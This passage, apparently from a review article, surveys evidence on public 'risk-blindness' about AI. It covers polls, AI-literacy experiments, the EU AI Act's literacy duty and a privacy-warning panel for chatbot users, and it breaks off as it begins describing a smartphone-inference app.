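# Interventions against public risk-blindness about artificial intelligence

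## What risk-blindness means and how far it describes the public

Risk-blindness about artificial intelligence (AI) is a failure to notice the technology's risks or to give them the weight the evidence supports. Some of these risks are small and everyday, such as a chatbot that invents a legal precedent or an app that keeps what its user typed. Others are lost jobs, faked videos and existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Psychologists, designers and campaigners have tried remedies including plain explanations of how AI works, displays that make a hidden risk visible, stories, arguments, on-screen warnings and advice to parents. Whether a remedy can work depends on whether people are risk-blind and, if so, to which risks.

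The term "risk-blindness" appears in a research plan by a group at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *Psychological determinants of risk perception about Artificial Intelligence* describes a project that began in October 2020 and has no end date. The group studies how risk perception, a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, varies with prior knowledge and with confidence in one's own judgement. It also studies how people then act, for instance whether they accept or reject an AI system's judgement. The group proposed to test ways of making risks tangible while people use a system, for example with a picture of the data traffic, and to use these tests to develop interventions that prevent "risk-blindness".

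IWM's hypothesis for the project would place risk-blindness mainly among experts rather than the public. It expected that laypeople know little about AI, and that their uncertainty may make them so cautious that they turn down its benefits. Experts may be more inclined to think the risks are controllable, and may also have a motive to play them down.

### Four conditions under one name

A nurse pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot to get a summary. She may not know that the company behind it can store what she types. She may know this but think it is no worse than e-mail. She may think that leaks happen only to careless people in other hospitals. Or she may believe in the risk, and have told a pollster so last week, but paste the notes anyway because her shift ends in ten minutes. She does the same thing in each case, but no single remedy will cover them all.

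If she did not know, someone can tell her. Risk denial is harder to address, because the person already knows the fact and explains it away, so a leaflet that repeats it will probably do little. The French sociologist Patrick Peretti-Watel described in 2003 how people justify risks that they go on taking, and *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) applies his theory to AI. The theory has three mechanisms. In scapegoating, people shift the danger on to a stigmatised group, which for chatbots might be students who cheat. In self-confidence, people believe they are especially able to manage the risk. In risk comparison, people compare the danger with a bigger or more familiar one until it looks small, as the nurse did with e-mail.

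Self-confidence is harder to judge because some people can manage the risk. A programmer who says she catches a chatbot's mistakes may be in denial or may be right, and the only way to find out is to count how many she catches.

Some people recognise the risks AI poses to others but not to themselves. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of programs that turn text into images. Participants knew that the programs threatened jobs, but were "oblivious of the potential personal risks", such as legal trouble over copyright. National polling shows a weaker form of this pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next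 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. Sixteen per cent expected a positive impact on society, and 23% expected one on themselves. Some of the gap is justified, because 22% of the sample had retired, and retired people can expect AI to destroy jobs while correctly believing that they won't lose one themselves.

The remaining case is the nurse who knew the risk and pasted the notes anyway. People can report low trust in a system, which is an attitude, and still rely on it, which means acting on its output. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an output that is wrong. More general knowledge does little for someone who already has it but does not think of it in time, so a remedy has to reach the nurse while she is typing.

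### The biases said to be behind it

Many psychological biases may contribute to risk-blindness. Optimism bias, the belief that bad events are less likely to happen to oneself, could explain why some people see the risk only for others. Normality bias is the assumption that things will go on working as they always have. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing view, helps sustain denial once it has started. Meier and colleagues add that strong fear can also lead to avoidance and denial, as a way of coping. Interventions that try to frighten people could therefore make risk-blindness worse.

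Most of the other biases can make people either overestimate or underestimate the risks of AI. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) covers many of them. Under the availability heuristic, people judge by whatever comes easily to mind, so a film about killer robots can make AI seem more dangerous and a flattering one can make it seem less so. Nobody can remember a human extinction, which may lead people to underrate that risk in particular. The illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe what one has heard many times, applies both to doomsday headlines and to a company's repeated claims that its product is safe. Events that stir vivid emotion are easier to recall and so seem more common. People also let one typical case stand for a whole field (the representativeness heuristic) and give too little weight to how often similar things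 happen in general (base-rate neglect). Either habit can produce too much worry or too little.

Researchers have mostly inferred how much of this happens with AI. Roy-Stang and Davies chose the biases they discuss because they seemed relevant, and propose experiments to test whether each one applies as predicted. Meier and colleagues deliberately looked only for underestimation of risk, so their interviews cannot show how common it is compared with alarm.

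### Whose estimate counts as correct

Calling people blind to a risk implies that the risk exists and that we know roughly how large it is. Some risks are easy to measure. For example, researchers can ask a chatbot a thousand factual questions, count the wrong answers, and compare that count with what users expected. The closer the two numbers are, the better the users' calibration, which is the match between a person's judgement of a risk and its actual level. Nobody can do this for job losses over the next 20 years or for extinction. Researchers have to rely on expert opinion instead, and experts disagree with the public and with each other.

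In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about AI's next ten years. Each person rated how likely, risky, useful and desirable they found 15 statements, drawn at random from a set of 71 that ranged from AI that "promotes innovation" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating for risk was about +35 among the public and about +19 among the experts. The average rating for usefulness was −5 among the public and +15 among the experts.

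The two groups also weighed risk against benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a person's overall verdict on AI from their risk and benefit ratings. Risk had a weight of −0.36 and benefit 0.70 among the public, compared with −0.20 and 0.62 among the experts. A point of benefit therefore counted about twice as much as a point of risk for the public, and about three times as much for the experts.

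This supports half of what the Tübingen group predicted, that laypeople would be more cautious than experts. It doesn't establish the other half, that experts play down the risks, because a gap between two groups can't show which one is misjudging them. The expert sample was also mixed. The researchers recruited it through their own networks and public e-mail addresses, and only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while most of the rest chose "well-informed". The two groups largely agreed on which developments would be good and which bad. Their average ratings of the 71 statements had a correlation of 0.86, out of a maximum of 1.

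The result reverses with a different choice of experts. For the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries, to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society. The experts ranked AI and big data first, ahead of climate change, for the first time. The public ranked them second, up from seventh. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes its expert panel as insurance professionals who work at AXA or belong to its networks. They know a good deal about losses but presumably less about how AI systems work. Ranking AI against risks such as climate change and war is also different from rating AI alone.

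AI experts and specialists in forecasting differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Emre Kazim and Stephan Ledain (2024) quote forecasts in which AI experts put the chance at 3%, about eight times the 0.38% given by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They conclude that the threat is low either way. But with about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 240 million lives, and a 0.38% chance is an expected loss of about 30 million. Someone who accepts either estimate and worries a great deal has not made an error, and on the numbers alone, neither has someone who accepts the lower estimate and carries on as usual.

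The claim that the public is blind to a risk is strong when the harm can be counted, but weak when the only standard is a panel's judgment, because the answer then depends on who is on the panel.

### A public that is worried already

An obvious objection to these interventions is that people do not need to be told about AI's risks, because many already worry about them. In the June 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs. In the February survey reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 71% thought that it would make their personal information less secure and 3% more secure. Gallup's *Americans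 Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 9% believe it does more good than harm. Only 27% had at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly.

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited, in per cent, has moved like this:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
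|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. The national figure has hardly changed since then, but only because a 13-point rise in concern among people under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. A claim that concern about AI is rising therefore needs to specify the age group.

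American opinion does not represent world opinion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness nearly equal overall, and often the same people felt both. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about AI products and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while those in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Warnings that would tell Americans little new might therefore still inform people in other countries.

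The objection holds against the crude version of the idea, at least in the United States, where 96% of adults have heard something about AI and far more fear it than look forward to it. It is much weaker against the narrower version, because people can have an attitude to AI as a whole without knowing about any particular risk. For example, a person can feel sure that AI will be bad for the country without knowing that a chatbot may make up its references.

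Concern doesn't determine what people do, either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots, so at least a fifth of adults must be in both groups. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, were also the most likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. Of the chatbot users, 42% had asked one for medical advice. Some of these people have no doubt weighed the risk and decided that the help is worth it, which isn't risk-blindness. Others are like the nurse at the end of her shift, and we can't tell from a poll how many people are in each group.

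### What people name without a prompt

Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied particular risks. In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans online and described an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They had written 24 scenarios to cover 12 "failure modes", meaning recurring ways in which a generative AI system (one that produces text or images), its makers or its users cause harm. In one scenario, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for a recipe. About half of the participants read only this setup and were asked what might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong, in this case a recipe with a nut-containing cereal and no warning, and judged how likely such a failure was in real life. Eight specialists in responsible AI had checked beforehand that the scenarios showed the intended failures.

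When participants had to come up with a failure themselves, they mostly named problems they could have noticed on their own screens. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8% of the answers, and hallucination, or false information presented as fact, appeared in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, though both are common in publicly reported incidents. When asked separately for their opinion of what generative AI can do, more than half gave only praise, and one participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

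This result may not measure ignorance. Participants could have known of risks they didn't mention, especially since the question asked for one example. Most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people imagine themselves using AI maliciously, so malicious use was likely to be mentioned less often. Ninety-three per cent of the sample already used generative AI, far above the national share. The few non-users mentioned the data problem more often, which suggests that some of the people most aware of that risk had avoided the technology and so were scarce in the sample.

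When Pew asked Americans directly whether AI will make their personal information less secure, seven in ten agreed. But hardly anyone mentioned data when Li and colleagues asked an open question about what could go wrong with a chatbot. The comparison is loose, because the category Li and colleagues used includes copyright as well as privacy, and the samples differ. Still, the results are consistent with people recognising the risk when someone else names it but not thinking of it unaided, which is about what one would expect if they knew of the risk and overlooked it in use.

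The form of a question also affects how likely people think a risk is. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier survey that asked about chatbot risks in the abstract. Its respondents thought most of the risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. The participants who read about Waso thought nearly all the risks were likely. Li and colleagues suspect that a concrete story makes a risk easier to relate to. If so, measurements of public risk perception depend partly on how the questionnaire presents the risks.

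### The case for less fear

Hilliard argues that interventions should reduce public fear of AI, not raise it. On this account, films such as *I, Robot* and excitable news coverage have fed an inflated fear that has grown into "mass hysteria" about doomsday. The harm is that frightened people withdraw from a technology they could help to shape. Hilliard names lack of education about AI as one of the greatest drivers of the fear, and proposes a framework for reducing it through public education, civic engagement, and the assurance and monitoring of AI systems. Two of the three authors worked at Holistic AI, an AI assurance company, so their employer sells part of the proposed remedy. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it does not refute it.

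Some evidence supports Hilliard. Brauner and colleagues found that the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it, and these were among the widest gaps between the two groups. If those experts are right, many people are too worried about the risk that the films are about.

The claim about education has less support. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, while their attitudes toward it became more negative. This is weak evidence, because people rated their own knowledge and the two trends may be unrelated. But Brauner and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, and others in which competence was associated with trust. As for robots, when Gottfried and colleagues asked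 Americans what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

Timing is also a problem, because reassurance that comes before safeguards will produce risk-blindness where there was none. Hilliard wants confidence to grow along with risk management, but the same paper cites a figure that almost 75% of organisations using AI had taken no steps to make it trustworthy.

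Still, the challenge is fair, and it means success can't be measured simply by how much more afraid people become. One person can fear a robot uprising too much and the loss of her own data too little, and an intervention that made her more afraid of everything would correct one mistake and worsen the other. The better aim is discernment, which means telling risky uses from safe ones and wrong answers from right ones. For example, one of Li and colleagues' participants had asked AI for recipes before, but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because AI makes mistakes and "It could be life and death".

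Brauner and colleagues also found that members of the public who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. The link was about half as strong among experts. Something can be both dangerous and useful, so many laypeople's risk ratings may partly reflect how much they like AI. An intervention that raises those ratings may have taught people about a danger or only made them like AI less, and a study can easily miss the difference.

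### How to read the experiments

To find out whether an intervention changes anything, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In a randomised experiment, they assign people at random either to receive the intervention or to join a comparison group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, temperament, politics and everything else, so the intervention probably caused any difference at the end.

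A before-and-after study measures the same people twice, often with no comparison group. This design is cheaper, but other events between the two measurements could also explain any change. Suppose a charity had run a year-long course on the dangers of AI from 2025 to 2026, and the share of its students who thought AI did more harm than good had risen by eight points. That rise would not show that the course worked, because by Gallup's figures the share in the whole country also rose by eight points. Over half an hour the news changes less, but answering a questionnaire about AI and then talking about AI can shift people's answers whatever the content of the talk. Meier and colleagues used this design in their interviews with 13 participants, and they call the results preliminary.

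Studies use different scales, so researchers often express results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around the average. The effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. For example, if people rate the danger of AI from 1 to 10 with an SD of 2, and the comparison group averages 5.0 while the group that saw a video averages 5.6, then *d* = (5.6 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.3. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical viewer of the video rates the danger higher than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size doesn't show whether 5.6 is closer to the truth than 5.0.

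A change in people's answers after an intervention may not reflect a change of mind. If a researcher shows people a film about the dangers of AI and then asks them how dangerous AI is, they can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it. Randomisation does not remove this demand effect, because only the group that saw the film got the hint. Researchers can reduce it by disguising the study's purpose, waiting some weeks before asking, or observing what people do, since few participants would keep checking a chatbot's sources for a month just to please a researcher.

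## Explaining AI to people

The Tübingen group that set out to prevent risk-blindness tested the effect of telling people how AI works and where it is in use, and found that on the whole this made them less averse to AI. Explaining AI is the simplest remedy if people overlook a risk because they lack this knowledge, but it assumes that knowledge makes people more careful. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot builds its sentences from statistical patterns may see why it can invent a reference, and someone who learns that employers rank job applicants with AI may think to ask whether the ranking is fair.

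### How AI works and where it is in use

In *Application or Functionality?*, Said, Wendt and Potinteu (2026) studied 513 people in Germany, a sample representative of the population in age and gender. Some participants received information about how AI works technically, and others about the areas in which people apply it. This is roughly the difference between explaining how a program learns to spot tumours from thousands of labelled scans and mentioning that hospitals have such programs. The researchers measured how far participants intended to use AI in a wide range of fields, including art, healthcare and transport, as well as their AI aversion, a reluctance to use or accept AI.

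Participants who learned what AI is used for had stronger intentions to use it than those who learned how it works. Information about applications also reduced aversion to AI, whether or not the researchers held age, gender, education and knowledge of AI constant. Information about how AI works reduced aversion only with these factors held constant, so the case for explaining applications is stronger.

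To find out how the information worked, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which splits a text's total effect on intention (*c*) into an effect through aversion (*ab*) and a remainder (*c′*), so that *c* = *c′* + *ab*. Here *a* is the change in aversion that the text produces, and *b* is the change in intention that goes with each additional point of aversion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text lowers aversion by 0.4 points and that each point of aversion goes with 0.5 points less intention. The effect through aversion is then (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.2 points of intention. If the text raises intention by 0.2 points in total, *c′* is zero and the mediation is called full. Said and colleagues reported full mediation, which means that the information changed people's intentions only by changing their aversion.

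The evidence that a text worked through aversion is weaker than the comparison between the texts, because researchers can decide what people read but not how averse they are. Aversion and intention also overlap. Someone who is reluctant to use AI will report little intention to use it, so the finding may show little more than that the text worked.

Neither measure shows whether readers' views became more accurate. A person's intention to use AI in healthcare can rise because she has learned that some diagnostic programs are good, or only because AI in hospitals now sounds ordinary. A demand effect is also possible, since readers of a text full of AI's uses may guess which answer the researchers would like. The experiment does show that informing people about AI and making them more cautious about it are different aims, and that the first can work against the second.

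### Why learning about AI can lower caution

The same group had found signs of this in earlier surveys. *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, 2023) reports two online studies, the first with 246 participants and the second with 495, a sample representative for age and gender. The more favourably participants weighed an AI application's opportunities against its risks, the more likely they were to use it. Their willingness also varied with the application's field, which was medicine, transport, media or psychology. These findings were correlations, and Schwesig and colleagues called for research into cause and effect, which the later information experiment partly supplied.

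In *Use Intention of AI Applications*, Potinteu surveyed 450 people about AI in health, elderly care, driving, data processing and art. People who knew more about AI and those who saw less risk in it were more willing to use it in general. These factors, together with perceived opportunities and people's social and emotional impressions of AI, predicted intention to use it better than trust or familiarity did. But attitudes about AI in one field did not carry over to others. For example, people who saw greater opportunities in AI for driving were more willing to use it for driving, but not in the other four fields. So a teacher who corrects a misjudgement about self-driving cars may not correct one about medical chatbots.

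Knowledge is also linked to perceived risk. For *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, Said, Schumacher and Huff surveyed 750 people about medical AI: 544 laypeople, 66 medical experts, 129 current or former students of AI and 11 AI experts. People who knew more about AI saw lower risks and higher benefits, as did people who rated their own knowledge of it as high. People with more medical expertise, by contrast, saw more risk. However, the 11 AI experts saw fewer benefits than the students and laypeople did, though the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

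The medical result suggests that it matters what people know about. A doctor who has seen the effects of a missed diagnosis can picture how a faulty program would harm a patient, even if she can't describe how the program learns. A programmer may understand how it learns without being able to picture that harm. If so, a course for nurses might do better to start with what goes wrong on a ward than with how neural networks work. None of these studies tested such a course, and medical experts may have other reasons to be wary, including a stake in having their own judgement relied on.

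Several mechanisms could explain why knowledge goes with lower perceived risk. People may reject a technology simply because they are unsure about it, as the Tübingen group supposed that laypeople do. Explaining the technology would then reduce their uncertainty and caution without reducing the risk. Describing AI's applications also largely means describing its benefits. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people who found AI more useful also tended to find it less risky, so hearing about a useful application may lower their estimate of the danger even if they hear nothing about the danger itself. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) draws a similar contrast from earlier research. People with more AI literacy tend to trust a system less when its workings are hidden, whereas people who see more practical value in AI tend to rely on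 it more.

Confidence is the remaining candidate. People who know a field well may feel that they control it, and may then discount risks that their knowledge doesn't reduce. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Said's group among the evidence that expertise often promotes overconfidence and greater risk-taking. Meier and colleagues count this self-confidence as a form of risk denial.

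Better-informed people who see less risk in AI aren't necessarily wrong. Someone who stops believing that every AI system is about to escape human control sees less risk and judges it more accurately. The Tübingen studies had no actual rate of harm to compare with people's judgements, so they can't show that knowledge causes risk-blindness.

### Whether AI literacy protects

Two sets of results cast doubt on the idea that AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use and judge AI systems, could make people less wary of AI in general and still protect them by helping them spot trouble. However, each set has a weakness at its most important point.

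Yu and colleagues surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them students, between November 2024 and February 2025. Most were on graduate programmes in computer science or data science at one private American university. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as "privacy/data security", from 1 to 5. They then read about ten applications, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits, and rated how risky each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it. The descriptions of the applications did not name any risk. Concern about the named risks averaged 3.70, while the applications averaged 2.98 for risk. (The paper also gives the second figure as 3.10, but its ten separate ratings average 2.98.)

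The fall varied by risk. Privacy dropped from 3.98 as a named risk to 3.14 in the smart home, and psychological harm from 3.63 to 2.38 when the application was an assistant that manages daily tasks. Bias dropped only from 3.37 to 3.10 on a platform that ranks job applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. Biased hiring software has had a good deal of publicity, which may be why students recognised the risk without a label.

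Averaging the published ratings by field of study shows where the overall drop comes from:

| Field of study | Students | Concern about named risks | Risk seen in applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 48 | 3.98 | 3.14 |
| Data science and analytics | 68 | 3.69 | 2.83 |
| Other fields | 23 | 3.15 | 3.11 |

The technical students were more concerned than the others when someone named the risk for them. When students had to find the risk themselves, the three groups' concern did not differ significantly, and the technical students were still more willing to adopt the applications. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation". The technical students may have learned the vocabulary of AI ethics but not how to recognize the same problems in a product.

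The ratings can also be read more charitably. A student may, without contradiction, care deeply about privacy and consider one particular smart-home assistant fairly safe, because the first question was about concern and the second about a device. No one established how risky the ten applications are, so the lower scores may be the accurate ones. The comparison group was also small, and its members got the survey link from acquaintances. People who choose to study AI presumably liked it already, which would explain their willingness to adopt it even if the teaching had no effect.

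In the chatbot study by Li and colleagues, concrete stories went with high estimates of risk. The results may differ because those stories included what went wrong, whereas these students read only what the product does. A concrete case seems to raise perceived risk when it describes the failure and to lower it when the reader has to imagine the failure. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that courses include accounts of real incidents and exercises in which students look for unlabelled risks. They did not test whether such exercises work.

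*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), from a group led by Aalto University in Finland, used tasks with right answers, so it could check people's judgments against a standard that these surveys lack. In the first of its two studies, 246 Americans answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

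Participants who took a test with ChatGPT's help got 12.98 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.50. ChatGPT did help, since the 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants who used it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often pasted the question in and accepted the reply.

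The confidence ratings measure discernment directly. Participants averaged 82 out of 100 for confidence in their right answers and 77 in their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was on average more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Confidence would therefore have been a poor guide for users deciding which answers to double-check.

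High scorers overestimated themselves too. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers got 16 and guessed 17.7. The low scorers were further off, but this would happen whenever everyone guessed about 16 or 17 regardless of their score. The gap alone therefore does not show the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at something to overrate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for shared overestimation and chance error, and found the effect in the earlier sample without AI but not among the ChatGPT users. In a second study with 452 people, they paid participants for accurate self-assessment and recruited their own comparison group without AI. The pattern was the same, so careless guessing is an unlikely explanation.

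The finding about AI literacy is much less secure than the one about overestimation. After the test, participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Answers on critical appraisal and practical use had no reliable link with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a much stronger claim than such a weak correlation supports.

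The questionnaire also relies on self-ratings. People who tend to overrate their logic may well overrate their grasp of machine learning too, which alone could produce the correlation. Participants who claimed more technical understanding did not get more problems right, so either technical understanding does not help with this task or the questionnaire measures it badly. A test of AI literacy with right and wrong answers could show which.

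How accurately people estimate their scores also depends on the AI model they use. If a model answers 17 of the 20 problems correctly, people who paste in the questions and guess that they scored 16.5 would be almost exactly right, although they would have learned nothing and could not say which three answers were wrong.

Haritz and colleagues argue that teaching about AI should explicitly aim to develop this sort of judgement. Pupils should learn when a system is likely to succeed and how it fails, so that their trust matches what it can do. In their example, children sort animal cards by visible features, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then write the rules as a program. At each stage they use a finished version, alter it and then make their own. A child whose tree has put a bat among the birds has seen a rule cause an error, and might look for similar errors elsewhere.

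Few current lessons go that far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, in which almost 60% of the entries for the most common type of learning had pupils do little more than press buttons or run a finished model. In another review, of 133 activities, about 3% covered both the technical and social sides of the same algorithm. The proposal is based on theories of learning and research on trust, and a trial would be needed to show whether children who sort the animals are later better at doubting a chatbot.

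### The duty to teach AI literacy in the European Union

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires providers and deployers to attend to the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Providers develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers use them professionally. 9am.works notes in a blog post for freelancers that the definition of a deployer excludes "personal non-professional activity" but includes a person who works alone and drafts a client's proposal with an AI assistant. A hospital that gives its nurses a chatbot must therefore attend to their AI literacy. Article 4 does not require anyone to teach people about AI for personal use, such as a nurse asking a chatbot about her own rash at home.

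Article 3(56) of the EU AI Act, which Haritz and colleagues quote, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it may do. The definition extends to "affected persons", such as a patient whose scan an AI system analyses, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording, under which organisations had only to consider the people on whom they would use a system when deciding what their staff should know.

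The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act and came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. The core sentence of the new Article 4, as 9am.works quotes it, requires "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and no longer mentions a sufficient level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations must still act but need not guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level of competence. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", a legal term for a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

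The change spares small firms from certifying what every employee understands, but it also lets employers meet their duty without making staff any better at recognising risks. A course that defines bias and privacy and then presents a dozen useful applications would touch on both the risks and the opportunities in the legal definition. Judging by the evidence from Tübingen, the applications would probably make staff more eager to use AI. Many of the students in the American survey could have passed the part about bias and privacy without taking the course.

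## Making risks visible

More teaching will do little for the nurse who knows the risk but doesn't think of it at the end of a shift. Some designers therefore show the risk on the screen while people are using AI, which is also the idea behind the Tübingen group's proposed picture of data traffic. This approach suits privacy because personal data leaves a phone or a browser without any visible sign, but a program can find a name or an address in a text and highlight it. Designers can't point in the same way to a job that AI will replace in ten years.

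### A panel that opens before the message leaves

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a privacy panel on ten computer science students at a public US university. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface that passed messages to GPT-4o. When a student pressed send, a detector in the browser searched the message for six kinds of personal data: names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. If it found any, the interface held the message back and opened a panel beside the conversation with a warning and a list of the items found.

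The student could click on an item to see it highlighted in the message, then choose to retract, fake or generalise it. Retracting replaced a phone number with the words "phone number". Faking put in an invented value, so that Cameron became Arron. Generalising kept part of the information, such as the year of a birth date or the state and ZIP code of an address. The panel also had shortcuts to two ChatGPT settings, one that stops the company from training its models on the user's content and one that turns off the chatbot's memory. Some questions and answers about privacy appeared below these. The student could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

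Each student did two sessions, one to four days apart, the first without the panel and the second with it. They sorted and summarised e-mails, searched housing and car-lease contracts for particular terms, and drafted messages while thinking aloud throughout. The researchers had filled the material with personal data and encouraged the students to treat it as real or as their own, but did not tell them that the study was about privacy.

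In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy and sent most of the personal data in their material. One cut the sender and recipient lines from some e-mails but stopped doing so in later tasks, and one hardly used the chatbot. A companion paper on the same students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), reports a questionnaire they had filled in at least a week earlier on what sensitive information is, why it needs protection and how to protect it in ChatGPT. All ten had answered that they could leave such information out, so ignorance can't explain why most of them sent it.

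With the panel, three students anonymised everything it flagged, two sent the flagged items unchanged (though one of them used the chatbot only to classify two e-mails), and five anonymised some items but not others. Those five usually asked themselves whether the chatbot needed the information. One kept the names in a car-lease contract because the chatbot would need to tell the people apart. Another, who was looking for clashes in a travel plan, generalised the addresses because the chatbot might have to estimate distances. Choosing in this way is close to discernment, which counting deleted items would not measure.

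Convenience also mattered. One student was usually happy to share names but retracted them because it took only a click. No student changed the two ChatGPT settings in the first session, although both were available from the profile icon. Five used at least one of them once the panel offered a shortcut. Another student said she would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing after opening the setting and reading ChatGPT's description, which emphasizes the benefits of sharing and mentions no privacy risk.

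At least a week after the second session, the students answered the first questionnaire again. The number who mentioned replacing individual details rather than leaving out whole passages rose from three to all ten. Mentions of retracting rose from two to nine, and of faking from one to seven. The students had learned what the buttons did, but their views on what counts as sensitive and why it matters hardly changed. This is unsurprising, since only two had opened the questions and answers and only one had read any of them. Seven also said the study had made them think more about privacy or be more careful, and one wrote of personal data, "I realized just how much of it I might've been leaking."

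Two students, however, found it tedious that the panel opened so often, especially over names they didn't consider private. More seriously, three at first believed the panel had already anonymised the items it listed. A user who made that mistake and pressed send would disclose all of those items while feeling safer than before.

This study recorded what people did, which is rare in research on awareness of AI's risks, but it was small and had no separate comparison group. Although the researchers alternated two sets of tasks between the sessions, the session without the panel always came first, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain some of the change. The panel was also a strong hint about that purpose. Nobody checked whether the students anonymised anything in their own chats the following week.

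### What a phone gives away

A person can look through her own calendar without noticing what a stranger could infer from it, because the inferences, unlike a name in a message, aren't written there. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE that shows people such inferences about themselves, and 465 adults in the United States tried it on their own phones.

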